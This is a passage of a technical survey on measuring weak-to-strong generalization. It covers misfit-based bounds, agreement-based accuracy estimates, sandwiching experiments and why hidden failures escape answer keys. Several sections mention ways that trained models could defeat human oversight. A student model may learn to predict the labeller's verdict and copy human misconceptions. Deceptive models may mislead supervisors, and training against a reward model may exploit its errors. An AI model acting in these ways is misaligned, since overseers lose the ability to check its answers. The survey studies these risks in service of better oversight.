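The last row assumes only that the supervisor does no worse than answering 0 every time. A tighter bound would need other evidence, such as the supervisor's record on similar questions with known answers, which might not carry over to harder ones.

The misfit also has to be measured on questions outside the student's training set. In this example, the strong model has many noisy extra features, which let it reproduce the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly. The misfit is therefore close to zero on the training questions, even though the student differs from its supervisor on new ones.

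### Why a larger misfit is not always better

It would be a mistake to read the theorem as advice to make the student disagree more. It covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has imitated its supervisor as closely as it can. Any other student can have a large misfit for bad reasons, as two more students in the same example show:

| Student's prediction | Misfit | Student error | Misfit / weak error | Actual PGR |
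|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6y (closest to the supervisor) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3y (training stopped halfway) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.83 | −0.23 |
| 0 (no training) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

The untrained student has the largest misfit and is the worst of the three. The student that stopped halfway through training is a more realistic worry, because its misfit includes signal it had not yet learned, and the formula counts that signal as error the student did not copy.

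Even so, stopping early is normal practice. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that Burns and colleagues needed it to keep students from overfitting to the weak labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, a student stopped early can filter out its teacher's noise and have a lower error than the teacher. Such a student's misfit combines rejected noise with unlearned signal, and the total doesn't show how much of each there is. Ridge regression, which pulls all predictions towards zero, causes a similar problem. Li and Cai show that the gain for a ridge student includes an extra term, and leaving it out can turn an apparent gain into a loss or the reverse.

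*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and a student that share the same set of possible functions, with the student trained to convergence on a limited number of labels. The shortage of labels confines the student's solution to a smaller space, so the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. Some misfit between the two can therefore come from too few labels rather than from superior knowledge in the student.

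Rejecting the teacher's errors can also improve a student only so far. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) works through a case where the teacher misses one component of the true function entirely. The student never learns that component either, and it improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops.

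### When the strong model cannot represent the truth

The condition most likely to fail is that the true function lies in the strong model's set. Charikar and colleagues relax it in a second theorem. If the best function in the set has error ε, the bound on the student's error grows by a term of order √ε, plus further terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Even a small ε can loosen the bound noticeably, since an ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1.

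For linear students, Li and Cai derive the exact range:

misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) ≤ gain ≤ misfit + 2√(ε × misfit)

Here ε is the ceiling's error, so the theorem still depends on the ceiling, but through an assumption instead of a measurement. With a misfit of 0.24 and a weak error of 0.40, PGR is exactly 0.60 if the ceiling is perfect. If the ceiling's error could be as much as 0.01, the gain could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34, and at an error of exactly 0.01, PGR could be from 0.36 to 0.87. Once the ceiling's error reaches a quarter of the misfit, or 0.06 in this example, the lower limit on the gain is zero.

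Li and Cai also construct two worlds that cannot be told apart using unlabelled data. Each question consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student's features include u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The true function is ½u + v in one world and −(½u + v) in the other.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
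| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Weak error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Ceiling error | 1 | 1 |
| PGR | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The supervisor, the student and the misfit are identical in both worlds, yet the student is worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. More unlabelled questions or more trained students would not help tell the two worlds apart. This seems to me the most important negative result here, because it rules out any general method for determining PGR from the models' answers alone.

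In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, but the bound failed on molecular data. They used eight small transformers to supervise MolBERT, a larger model pretrained on molecules, on three datasets of molecular properties. They describe the gain as accurately characterised by the misfit, but in all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset they tabulate, the student's average error was above the bound's upper limit, the weak error minus the misfit. On the Lipop dataset it was higher by 0.04 to 0.17, with student errors between 1.07 and 1.24. In five of the other 16 combinations the limit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the error terms in their second theorem.

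The same quantity was more useful for choosing among supervisors. Picking the supervisor with the smallest value of weak error minus misfit gave the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, FreeSolv, it gave a student with an error of 5.00, when the best available student had an error of 3.84. This rule requires an answer key to calculate the weak errors.

Charikar and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two models, and the misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. It also matched a loss without the swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger model then learned the poorer representation. The same misfit can therefore indicate a gain or a loss of about the same size, depending on which model represents the task better.

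### Other losses and the gap between loss and accuracy

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where models output probabilities and training minimises cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this case using Bregman divergences, a family of losses for which a version of Pythagoras' theorem still holds. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, taken from the student to the supervisor. The student has to minimise the divergence in that direction, the reverse of the usual training objective.

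Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set, because averaging the probabilities from two of them usually gives probabilities that no single classifier could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the strong model, which adds an error proportional to 1/√k.

They tested the method with k = 100, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger versions of itself on four text datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem it should exceed the gain by no more than the small error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's main explanation is that the strong models could not represent the truth, since even those trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. The misfit tracked the gain more closely when they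 scored the models against the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels, a stand-in answer key that satisfies the theorem's assumption.

They also warn that the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement in accuracy. Suppose the right answer to two questions is "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.01. It gets one question right, with an average loss of 2.64. A student that gives 0.49 for both has a much lower loss, 0.71, but gets both wrong. Since published PGR figures for classification normally use accuracy, a lower limit on the share of the loss gap recovered is not a lower limit on those figures. In the experiments, though, accuracy mostly rose with the misfit.

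*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes two of the original theorem's assumptions, that the set of functions is convex and that it contains the truth. The new bound holds on average over training runs and has an extra term, which is the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by the student's distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. With squared loss, one can solve the inequality for the student's error, but the answer still depends on that distance. In practice nobody can compute the average supervisor directly, so the paper suggests approximating it with several supervisors. The result explains more cases than the original theorem, but the bound is harder to calculate.

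These results either concern how the student uses features it already has or leave open how training changes them. Awano and Suzuki analyse a small neural network that adjusts its features, and prove that it can pick out the right one from weak supervision if pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small subspace containing that feature. This supports the idea that weak labels elicit existing knowledge, but it doesn't provide a way to compute how much.

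### Accuracy from agreement alone

A much older statistical approach to missing answer keys is to compare several judges with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it for clinicians who assess the same patients, and Hui and Walter (1980) for diagnostic tests with no perfect test to check them against. The idea is that judges who make mistakes independently will agree mostly when they are right.

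The simplest case has three yes/no predictors. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common among the true answers, that each predictor is equally accurate on both, and that their errors are independent. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of predictor i. Two predictors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

Aᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

which rearranges to

(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1) = 2Aᵢⱼ − 1

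Three predictors give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose predictors 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. Writing bᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, the equations are

b₁b₂ = 0.24, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.16, so b₁ is 0.4, b₂ is 0.6 and b₃ is 0.8. The accuracies are therefore 70%, 80% and 90%. Reversing every sign gives a second solution (30%, 20% and 10%), which one can exclude by assuming that the predictors are better than chance.

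If these three predictors were the weak model, the student and the ceiling model, PGR would be 0.5, and we could calculate it without an answer key. Sampling error isn't much of an obstacle either. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for the first predictor has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 points with an answer key.

Unfortunately, training the student on the supervisor's labels breaks the independence assumption, since the student learns some of the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct answers. Take the same true accuracies on 1,000 questions. Independent errors would put about 60 of the student's 200 mistakes on questions that the supervisor also gets wrong. Suppose that copying raises this to 150. The student and supervisor now agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%, while their agreement with the third predictor is unchanged. The equations give:

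| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| Student | 80% | 80% | 97.4% |
| Third predictor | 90% | 90% | 75.3% |

The method treats the extra agreement as evidence that both models are right. The best predictor now appears to be the worst because it disagrees with two models that agree with each other. With the third predictor as the ceiling, the estimated PGR is −2.5 instead of 0.5.

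Other AI models would not necessarily make better independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes dependence among AI judges to overlapping pretraining data, shared architectures and reused prompts, and models that dependence explicitly instead of assuming independence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) contrasts methods that make assumptions about how a model errs with methods that correct its labels using a random sample of known answers. The correction methods work even when the judge is unreliable, but every new application needs its own labelled sample.

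Li and Cai ask what agreement could reveal about students. Each supervisor's errors must be independent of the other supervisors' errors and also unrelated to the predictions of students trained on those other supervisors. With three or more such supervisors, unlabelled data determine the best way to weight them except for one unknown number. But the data don't determine whether the resulting student beats its supervisor, which is the comparison in the numerator of PGR.

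### Predicting the result from the two representations

Xue and colleagues study the models' internal representations rather than their answers. The weak supervisor makes mistakes where its representation can't express the correct pattern of answers. The strong student copies only the mistakes that its own representation can express. The result should therefore depend on the overlap between what the supervisor cannot learn and what the student can.

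To measure this, they run both models on the same unlabelled questions and keep the main directions of variation in each model's features. From these they build two matrices. P_weak keeps the patterns of answers that the weak model can learn, and P_strong does the same for the strong model. The product P_strong(I − P_weak), where I is the identity matrix, keeps the patterns that only the strong model can learn. Xue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

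distance between student and ceiling model ≈ ‖P_strong(I − P_weak)y‖² / n

where y lists the correct answers to the n questions. This is the part of the gap that remains open, but the formula still contains the correct answers. They remove them by considering the worst case, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any list of answers. This number, the operator norm, is their label-free predictor. The distance from the ceiling model is at most the square of the norm times the average squared label.

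This worst-case bound can be loose. In the toy example, the student's distance from the ceiling model is 0.16, but the bound gives 0.40, which equals the supervisor's error, so it doesn't guarantee any gain. A second version of the bound gives 0.16 in this example, but in general it includes the ceiling's error, which is unknown in the target setting.

Xue and colleagues therefore used the norm to predict trends. In each of three setups, they kept the strong model fixed, varied the supervisor, and checked whether the student's error increased with the norm.

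| Tasks | Strong model | Supervisors | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final linear layer |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 models of the same kind | Final linear classifier |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

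The reported rank correlations are strong on all eight datasets. Some small molecular models were better supervisors than larger ones, probably because they had more pretraining, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller language models, the norm was still a good predictor of the student's error, while model size was a poor one.

The language model result needs some caution because Xue and colleagues used the students' true errors to tune the predictor's settings separately for each dataset, then reported the best correlation. The worst correlation across the range of settings they tried was still around 0.6, so the relationship doesn't depend entirely on tuning. In the target case, however, where the true errors are unknown, nobody could tell which settings were good.

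Even a perfect rank correlation would not give PGR. Three students with errors of 20%, 21% and 22% have the same ranking as three with errors of 5%, 20% and 60%. Converting the norm into an error requires a curve fitted on tasks with known answers, and that curve may differ on harder tasks.

Ranking students by error can give a different order from ranking them by PGR, because changing the supervisor also changes the baseline of the gap. With a ceiling of 90% accuracy, a supervisor at 60% and a student at 75% give a PGR of 0.5. A supervisor at 80% and a student at 82% give a PGR of only 0.2, even though the second student is better. And since the predictor depends mainly on the two pretrained models, it is of little use for comparing training methods on the same pair, which is what researchers mostly use PGR for.

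### Which assumptions one can check

A researcher in the target setting would have the models, their answers and unlimited unlabelled questions, but no answer key. That is enough to check some of the assumptions above.

| Assumption | Possible check without an answer key |
|---|---|
| The strong model's available functions form a convex set | Yes, by design: train only a final linear layer, with squared loss |
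| The student is the closest function to the supervisor | Largely: solve for the best linear layer, then see whether the misfit on new questions stops changing as labels are added |
| The true function is in the strong model's set | No, although a misfit larger than the weak error would disprove it |
| The weak error is below some limit | Only from the range of possible answers or from performance on other tasks |
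| The predictors' errors are independent | Partly, with four or more predictors |
| The norm translates into a particular student error | No |

The check on independence works because four predictors have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies. If the predictors' errors are independent, (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) must equal (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1), and a clear difference shows that some predictors share mistakes. An estimated accuracy above 100% is another warning sign. In the copying example, the student's estimated accuracy reaches 101% if the student shares 175 of its 200 mistakes with the supervisor.

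Neither check detects a mistake that all the predictors share. Suppose every predictor responds to whether an argument is persuasive rather than correct, and their errors in judging persuasiveness are independent. The equations then hold perfectly, but the accuracies they give are for recognising persuasive arguments. This is a serious problem for tasks beyond human ability, where people and models trained on human judgments could easily share a misconception.

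Estimating only the numerator, the student's gain over its supervisor, requires little information about the correct answers. For squared loss, Li and Cai show that the gain depends on them only through the average product of the true answer and the difference between the supervisor's and student's answers. In one of their simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to keep the chance of misjudging whether there was a gain at 10%. On a yes/no task, the missing number is p, the share of disagreements on which the student is right. Estimating p requires someone who can judge a random sample of those disagreements. If the student and supervisor disagree on 25% of questions and an expert finds the student right on 80 of 100 sampled disagreements, the gain is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

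## Experiments that hide known answers from the supervisor

The most direct way to test how well weak supervision works is to take tasks with known answers, hide the answers from the supervisor and use them only for scoring. Bowman and colleagues did this in 2022 with people as supervisors, and Burns and colleagues did it in 2023 with small language models as supervisors. The models they studied are long out of date, but researchers still use both designs and much the same argument for extending the results to tasks that nobody can score.

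### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people two kinds of multiple-choice questions that they could not reliably answer on their own. The exam questions came from MMLU, a benchmark drawn mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark in which each question is about a short story of about 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes, and they could clear its memory and ask again.

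| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the expert estimates as a stand-in ceiling, a person with the assistant closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the reading questions. Some of this gain needed no oversight, because a program that prompted the assistant well and copied its answers would have scored 65.6% and 66.9%. With those scores as the baseline, the participants closed 40% and 37% of the remaining gap.

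The participants were often overconfident. Answers that received the highest possible confidence in the vote, 99%, were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions. Most answers reached that level. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that the assistant made confidently, because they didn't know the subject well enough to object. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor way to estimate accuracy when there is no answer key.

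Participants learned effective tactics, such as trusting the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic, and asking about each answer option separately, with a reset in between. But the interface showed them the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not have. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, deciding for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so participants probably learned little from the feedback over the long run, though they could have learned a lot from the first few questions.

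Bowman and colleagues also used the answer key in deciding who took part. They excluded two people who had scored 84% and 89% without help, against averages of 57% and 49% for the others. Excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the assistant does not help.

### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of about ten million. With ordinary finetuning on weak labels, students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the margin varied widely.

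| Task | PGR with ordinary finetuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even for very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% for narrow gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the replies |

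The confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, their own answer gets up to 75% of the weight. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student currently favours "no". At the 75% weight, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training pushes the student towards its own answer and away from the supervisor's.

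With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning.

For chess, Burns and colleagues used a different method, which they call bootstrapping. The small model labelled puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the strongest. Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, helped only a little on the language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. Extra training on the replies raised PGR for reward modelling by 10 to 20 points, but no method worked in all three settings.

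EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising Llama 3 8B. Every model was nearly perfect on four datasets, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so it must have lost by a fairly large margin on some of the other five. EleutherAI also tried retraining on the student's own labels, discarding suspicious labels, and reading answers from the model's internal activations. None of these improved results consistently.

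### Predicting a task that nobody has tested

If a new task is like a random draw from the same pool as n tested tasks, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the lowest PGR, because each task is equally likely to rank last. A negative PGR would be lower than all of EleutherAI's 21 positive results, so these results suggest that a 22nd dataset of the same kind has at most about a 5% chance of one.

However, checking whether a complicated program is safe to run is a new kind of task, not another dataset of the same kind, and Burns and colleagues tested only three kinds. Even if we pretend that the kinds were drawn at random, there is a one-in-four chance that the new one would have a lower PGR than all three. The lowest overall was about 10%, for reward modelling.

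Trends in gap recovery carry over between tasks no more reliably than levels do. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess. Recovery on reward modelling, the task closest to actual alignment training, was 10%, far below what the language results would suggest. For a new task similar to reward modelling, 10% seems a better first guess than the language median.

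Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward modelling results as an open question. Goel and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the variation among language tasks. They found that students gained more where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, but identifying those mistakes requires the correct answers.

### How the hidden answers reached the methods

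Burns and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the students' training labels, but the answers still influenced the results, most clearly through the choice of when to stop training. When the gap between the models was wide, a student often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling, a large gain for a task where PGR is usually 10%.

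On the language tasks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop training added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early, since its bounds imply that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels. A developer in the target setting could stop early but, without the correct answers, could not find the best moment. The confidence loss makes this less of a problem. For wide gaps, it reduced the advantage of stopping by the correct answers from about 15 points to about 5.

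The confidence loss itself uses the fact that half of the correct answers are "yes". When it rounds the student's answers to yes or no, it sets the threshold so that exactly half of each batch comes out as "yes". This suits the language datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them using the correct labels. They report that setting the threshold this way made little difference in most cases but improved results considerably in a few. On a real task, the share of "yes" answers may be unknown, and they suggest estimating it from the supervisor's predictions, which could be biased.

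The choice of methods also depended on the answers. Burns and colleagues tried dropout, stronger weight decay, rephrased questions, averaged weights and several other techniques, but set them aside because they did not improve accuracy. This selection has two effects, and excluding some tasks from it removes only one of them.

Choosing the method with the highest measured score can exaggerate how good it is. If ten methods all have a true PGR of 0.40, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured score will be 0.48 on average. Testing the winner on new tasks brings the estimate back to 0.40. Burns and colleagues did this by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. The confidence loss still worked, which is good evidence that its advantage was real.

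The other effect remains, because a developer who had only tasks without known answers would face the same list of plausible techniques with no way to tell which one worked. Held-out tasks show that a method chosen using known answers carries over to similar tasks, but the developer still needs those answers to choose it. The problem is larger when a program automatically chooses methods by PGR, as Anthropic's AI agents did.

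### The inference to the target setting

Suppose a method reaches a PGR of 80% in one of these experiments, and a developer concludes that it will bring out most of what a superhuman model knows about a task that nobody can check. For the conclusion to follow, all of these must be true:

1. Developers can choose, tune and stop the method without correct answers from the target task.
2. The student finds the supervisor's mistakes about as hard to copy in the experiment as it would find human mistakes.
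3. The strong model's knowledge is about as hard to bring out in the experiment as in the target setting.
4. PGR on the tested tasks predicts PGR on the untested ones.
5. The answer key registers the failures that matter.

The evidence on early stopping and method choice suggests that developers could do without answers from the target task if they could use a method from tasks where the answers are known. Their results would then depend on how well that method transfers to the target task.

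### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say. If it trains on human labels, it may learn to predict the labeller's verdict instead of giving its own best answer. Burns and colleagues name this as one of two important differences between their experiment and the real problem, because their strong models had no comparable practice predicting small models. In their experiment, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy and training rewarded copying.

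To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues built a case where the student could easily copy the supervisor. Both were simple classifiers that used the features one of their models computes for science questions. The supervisor could use only some of these features, but the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student scored little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student scored much higher.

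They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the noise was added, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Human labels contain both kinds, so a student may well correct a labeller's lapses of attention and still learn the labeller's misconceptions.

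In the most extreme test, the prompt included a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

A real model would have to infer what its labellers believe, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, the 0.8 clearly depends on copying being difficult. The analysis by Xue and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If a student copies only the mistakes its own representation can express, a model trained on human text can probably copy most human mistakes.

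One way to check would be to use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest seeing whether the results look similar when third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models. But experiments with people can take weeks to set up, and a participant can spend tens of minutes on a single hard question.

Researchers can save most of that time by giving the non-expert's role in sandwiching to a weak model as well. This approach, called artificial sandwiching, can reduce a trial to a few hours. It is useful for discarding protocols that don't work at all, but it has a serious weakness as a test of oversight. If the assistant differs from the weak model only in being more capable, the weak model's best policy is to accept whatever the assistant says. A protocol could therefore score well by encouraging this deference, which would be dangerous with an untrustworthy assistant.

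The experimenter therefore has to create a conflict, for instance by having the assistant argue for a wrong answer. In chess, the assistant could sometimes recommend moves that lose in ways a weak player would miss. The test then covers only the kinds of conflict the experimenter thought of. It also gives no practice with misunderstandings between people and language models, or with getting people to express what they want.

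### Models have already seen human-level answers

The other difference Burns and colleagues name is pretraining leakage. Their strong models' pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, with answers. A superhuman model may have worked out its most valuable knowledge itself, so that it appears in no text, and such knowledge might be harder to elicit. Bowman and colleagues make a similar point about their exam questions, since multiple-choice questions are common on the web.

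Leakage can make PGR look good even when the supervision contributes almost nothing. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model to supervise a 13-billion-parameter one on five sets of general-knowledge questions, with these average scores:

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 0 |
| Strong model before any training on the task | 73.8% | 0.81 |
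| Strong model trained on a random selection of weak labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

The student has a PGR of 0.83, but the same model would have had 0.81 with no supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, like Goel and colleagues, instead measure improvement from the untrained strong model, and by that measure the weak labels recovered only 12% of what was possible. It seems wise to report the untrained score alongside any PGR, since otherwise the supervisor gets credit for what the model could already do. Burns and colleagues reported it for chess and found that some strong students did worse after training with a much weaker supervisor than with no finetuning.

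There is also evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the strong DINO models had learned from pictures without labels, so they had never seen the right answers. Students built on these models still closed roughly half of the gap. The result shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model never saw expressed as answers. But people can easily name what is in a photograph, so the experiment is only weak evidence about knowledge that no person has.

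*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracks how the effect develops across hundreds of snapshots of Pythia and OLMo models saved during pretraining. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition. Snapshots also performed better the more they encoded concepts as simple directions in their activations.

These results could mean that pretraining helps because it exposes a model to human-level answers, or because it builds good general features that would also support superhuman knowledge. Someone could try to separate these explanations by removing all text about a task from the pretraining data and retraining the model, but that would be expensive for a large model.

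### Whether PGR carries over from one task to another

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on this, mostly as a by-product of testing new methods. The clearest warning comes from Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), whose *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* repeats the image experiment, with AlexNet supervising a DINO model, and changes only the pictures. On ordinary photographs, like those AlexNet had trained on, PGR was positive. They then had AlexNet label photographs degraded in 19 ways, and trained and tested the student on those. For 11 of the 19, the student scored below its supervisor.

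Even with the same models and categories, a good PGR on clean photographs did not guarantee a positive PGR on degraded ones. This matters for the target setting, where human supervisors would almost by definition be judging unfamiliar material.

Jeon and colleagues also propose a remedy, RAVEN, which trains several supervisors and has the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. In most cases it learned to give the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels. RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33% to 57% across three kinds of task with unfamiliar data.

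Conclusions about the size of the gap between the two models don't transfer well either. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements on alignment tasks when the models were closer in size. This resembles the chess results and is the opposite of the language results, although the paper measures improvement in alignment scores rather than PGR.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues run a more detailed test that compares several ways of choosing which weak labels to train on. Their own method is a trust function, a small network that estimates whether the supervisor's answer is right, taking its internal activations as input. The table gives the share of the possible improvement over the untrained model that students recovered on the same general-knowledge questions.

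| Weak labels used for training | OLMo2 student, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3 student, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 12.2% | 86.8% |
| Those on which two weak models agree | 39.2% | 75.0% |
| Those that a separate reward model rates highly | 62.2% | 88.2% |
| Those that the trust function rates highly | 95.9% | 101.3% |

The same method worked best for both students, which is encouraging, but a random selection of weak labels recovered seven times as much of the gap in one model family as in the other. Testing only one family would therefore have given a poor estimate of how much ordinary weak supervision achieves in the other. Requiring two weak models to agree tripled the recovery for OLMo2 but appeared to reduce it for Qwen3, though the drop is only 0.9 points of accuracy and may be noise.

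The trust function needs labelled training questions, but these can come from a different benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU for the general-knowledge tests, and on easier mathematics problems for the harder mathematics tests. In the mathematics tests, students recovered 89% to 93% of the possible improvement. The trust function worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

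*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier was trained only on science exam questions, but it worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and harder mathematics problems.

Training on easy tasks can fail to improve performance on hard ones, even with perfect labels. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

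These results suggest that a method's advantage carries over reasonably well between tasks with the same format and similar data, but its PGR carries over poorly. None of these papers includes the most useful test, which would be to rank many methods by PGR on one group of tasks and check how well that ranking predicts their order on a different kind of task.

### Failures that nobody can see

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (John Wentworth, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Engineers usually succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. This stops working when they cannot see the problem, and Wentworth argues that the most dangerous AI failures will be hidden ones, since people would probably have fixed those they could see.

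Wentworth gives the example of a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The developers remove the messages, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same problem, because it rewards a model for avoiding the errors people notice and leaves the others in place.

In another example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, and finds that it works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking a second AI may not help. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell whether to believe an adviser who said the strange powder would explode or one who said it was part of a harmless ritual.

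This objection applies to PGR even if researchers fix both differences that Burns and colleagues name. Every task in these experiments has an answer key, but the defining difficulty of the target tasks is that nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding more tasks with answer keys doesn't help, because they lack that difficulty too. If researchers choose methods by PGR for years, they will remove the failures that answer keys reveal and learn nothing about the rest. Jeon and colleagues could discover that weak supervision fails on degraded photographs, and work on a remedy, only because the photographs had labels.

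Burns and colleagues set part of this problem aside by assumption. They assume that pretrained models will not have long-term goals, and so will have no reason to deceive their supervisors. They also assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computing power above their supervisors. If both assumptions hold, the experiments are much closer to the intended application, and Wentworth's objection is weaker though still relevant. They also leave open whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable when another model is trained against it. Such training tends to find and exploit the reward model's errors, so hidden failures would do the most damage there.

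AI researchers can make failures visible by building testbeds, which are problems similar to the real one but much easier to score. Aerospace engineers similarly test parts in vacuum chambers and on vibration rigs because they can't launch a rocket for every test. In AI, one team can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether another team's tools find it. Researchers can also train a model on questions that ten-year-olds can answer and test it on questions that need a doctorate, as a substitute for the step from human to superhuman questions. These tests measure the quality of the tools and the people using them, not the safety of a particular system.

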